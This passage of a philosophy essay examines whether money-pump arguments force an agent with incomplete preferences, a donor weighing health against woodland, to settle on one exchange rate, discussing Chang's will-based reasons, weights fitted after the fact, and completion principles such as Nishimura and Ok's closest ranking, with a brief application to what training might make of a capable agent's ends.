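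If she expects both sets of offers and signs a separate contract for each, she wastes something. One contract has her swap E− for B, and the other has her swap B for A. If the two offers are equally common, each pair of swaps leaves her with B and A, which total (11, 11), while refusing both would have left her with E− and B, which total (11.8, 11). To avoid this, she needs a single contract that covers every offer she expects, whose gains the members would also have to divide.

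### Deliberation and commitment

Thinking harder could settle the matter. Suppose the donor realises she has been counting one of the benefits of forests twice, and narrows her range to between 0.52 and 0.58. She now ranks the three projects A, A−, B without choosing an exact weight. A money pump might have prompted her to think again, but she changed her mind because of a fact about forests. Further thought could equally have led her to favour woodland or to leave her range as it was.

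Gustafsson's comparison with a calculator doesn't help the donor choose a weight, because a calculator's method is correct only if it gives the right sums. If there is no right answer about how much health matters compared with woodland, she can adopt a method based on any weight in her range without making a mistake.

Chang thinks that people can sometimes supply the missing reason themselves. In *Hard Choices* (2017), she distinguishes *given reasons*, which come from facts outside the will, from *will-based reasons*, which an agent creates by committing to something. When the given reasons for two options are on a par, the agent can commit to a feature of one of them. Someone torn between philosophy and law might commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy, and so make it true that she has most reason to become a philosopher.

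Chang accepts that another person in the same position might commit to the financial security of law instead. A third might drift into either career because it is easier or would please her parents, and this is rational too. Commitment can therefore select a ranking, but rationality doesn't require the donor to commit, let alone to commit to health rather than woodland.

Given reasons limit what commitment can achieve. Chang uses this limit to answer the worry that people could will themselves into having reasons to maim or murder. The donor could create a reason to favour B over A, but committing to the clinic wouldn't make A− better than A.

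Many philosophers doubt that anyone can create reasons by willing them. Broome, for example, worries that people could then justify a bad act just by deciding on it. Chang holds that commitments operate only where the given reasons have run out. This limit answers the worry in the most alarming cases, but it doesn't explain how willing creates a reason. *Do We Have Normative Powers?* grants that such powers seem mysterious, and argues that social practices, normative principles, human interests and values can't adequately explain them. Chang's earlier essay *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* bases the case for these powers on love. On Chang's account, committing to a partner creates a reason, rather than just triggering an existing one as a promise does.

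Even if Chang is right, a commitment is not the same as a completion. Chang distinguishes commitments from resolute choice because someone can undo a commitment a moment later. If the donor redirected her pledge out of commitment to the forest, then changed her mind and committed to the clinic, she would end up with A−. To be safe from the broker, she would have to turn her commitment into a lasting preference.

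### Weights that fit afterwards

A long series of choices doesn't necessarily settle the weight. A total that isn't dominated always fits at least one weight, but that weight describes what the agent did and needn't have guided her choices.

Suppose the donor makes ten grants, each time choosing between A and B, and cares only about the totals. If she funds seven clinics and three reserves, she gets (65, 45). Only a weight of exactly 0.5 fits, because both projects are best choices only at that weight. The same weight fits every other split that includes both kinds of project. She may have chosen seven and three because of a quota or a family compromise, without believing that the two ends deserve equal weight. If she funds ten clinics, every weight from 0.5 to 0.6 fits.

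If she had chosen a different undominated total, a different set of weights might have fitted. So the argument for a fixed exchange rate shows only that some set of weights must fit, not which one.

Clifton and DiGiovanni make this point about probabilities. Arguments from dominated strategies show that it must be possible to model an agent as if it had some prior, or set of starting probabilities. But the prior that fits its decisions afterwards may have nothing to do with what it consciously believes.

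A commenter on their essay argued that the fitted probabilities must at least be ones the agent finds acceptable. The agent might have to bet on any question, and it must commit to odds in advance to avoid a dominated policy. It could permissibly bet only at odds within its own range. Similarly, the donor's total will fit a weight within her range if she avoids dominated plans and can mix her options. But she was free at the outset to choose a plan that fitted a different weight in the range.

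### Principles that would narrow the range

A defender of the opposite view can reply that coherence doesn't have to select a completion by itself. Clifton and DiGiovanni think that people need substantive principles as well as coherence to arrive at particular beliefs, such as the principle of indifference or a preference for simpler hypotheses. The donor might be able to use similar principles to decide how to weigh her ends.

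Treating the two ends equally, the obvious candidate, doesn't settle the choice, because the effect of weighting each end at 0.5 depends on the scales. If she had scored woodland out of 20 instead of 10, doubling all its scores, equal weights would be the same as a weight of one third on health on the original scale. That weight is outside her range, so using it would reverse some of her existing preferences. To justify equal weights, she needs a reason to think a point of health is worth a point of woodland, and she couldn't say whether it is.

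Economists have studied other principles for completing preferences under uncertainty. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) starts from an incomplete ranking and adds different assumptions, each of which produces a different complete ranking. An axiom of caution leads to ranking options by their worst expected value across the range of probabilities. *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (2020) also covers the opposite rule, ranking by the best expected value, and mixtures of the two.

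The donor could apply such rules to her range of weights. Project D, the larger park, scores 5.4 at every weight, so the rules treat it very differently:

| Rule | A | B | Even gamble on A and B | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst score in the range | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| Best score in the range | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| Score at a weight of 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| Score at a weight of 0.45 | 5.25 | 5.75 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

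All four rules keep her existing strict preferences, including her preference for the gamble over D. Further axioms narrow the choice. The convexity requirement that Quah and Tang study rules out the best-score rule, which ranks the gamble below both of its possible results. Independence rules out the worst-score rule as well. That rule ranks D above A, but ranks an even gamble on D and B, whose worst score is 5.2, below an even gamble on A and B. But independence allows every weight in her range, including 0.45 and 0.5.

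A more neutral principle would be to change her preferences as little as possible. *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations* (Nishimura and Ok 2023) shows that the result depends on how the change is measured. The standard measure counts the comparisons on which two rankings disagree. By that measure, all the donor's rankings without ties are equally close to her present preferences, because each adds two comparisons, one between B and A and one between B and A−.

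Nishimura and Ok prefer to measure the distance between two rankings by comparing what each would permit an agent to choose from every possible menu. By their measure, each of the three rankings without ties is at a distance of 3 from the donor's preferences, and the ranking that puts A− level with B is at a distance of 2. The ranking that puts A level with B, and both above A−, is at a distance of only 1, and it fits a weight of 0.5. They also prove a more general result for options on a square grid, where one option beats another if it is higher on one coordinate and no lower on the other. The closest complete ranking orders these options by the sum of their two coordinates.

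Choosing the closest ranking comes nearest to selecting a completion from the agent's existing preferences alone, but the result depends on which other projects are on the list. If the list also includes B+, a slightly better reserve, the closest ranking puts A level with B+ and so above B. If it includes A+ instead, the closest ranking puts B level with A+ and so above A. The measure also does not reflect how far her range extends in each direction. With a range from 0.3 to 0.55, she would have the same gaps among A, A− and B, and the closest ranking would again put A level with B. Nishimura and Ok treat all options symmetrically. They caution that a similar result for ranking sets of options is not an argument for using that ranking when there are reasons to distinguish the sets' members.

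One of these principles may still be right. But if the donor accepted that her two ends deserved equal weight on her scale, she would already be indifferent between A and B, and no broker would be needed to complete her preferences. A money pump could at most give her a reason to look for such a principle.

### How far this would reshape her ends

If rationality requires complete preferences, it can require the donor to change how she trades one final end for another. She would not gain a new end. She would still want health and woodland for their own sakes, and she would keep all the preferences she began with.

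The change would be modest for her, because her range was already narrow. It could be enormous for the second donor, who prefers a project only when it is better for one end and no worse for the other. She might settle on a weight of 0.001 and spend the rest of her life planting trees. Reason would have required only that she settle on some weight, and her habits, the offers she expected or her own will would have determined which one. But an observer could easily conclude that reason had led her to care about little besides planting trees.

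This also limits what we can infer from the predictive claim about the ends of capable agents. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer, evolution or a training process might complete an agent's preferences before it starts trading. To predict the completed preferences, we would need to know what that process favoured, as well as that it removed gaps. Two agents could start with the second donor's preferences, and one could end up with a weight of 0.001 on health and the other with 0.999, and no money pump would work on either.
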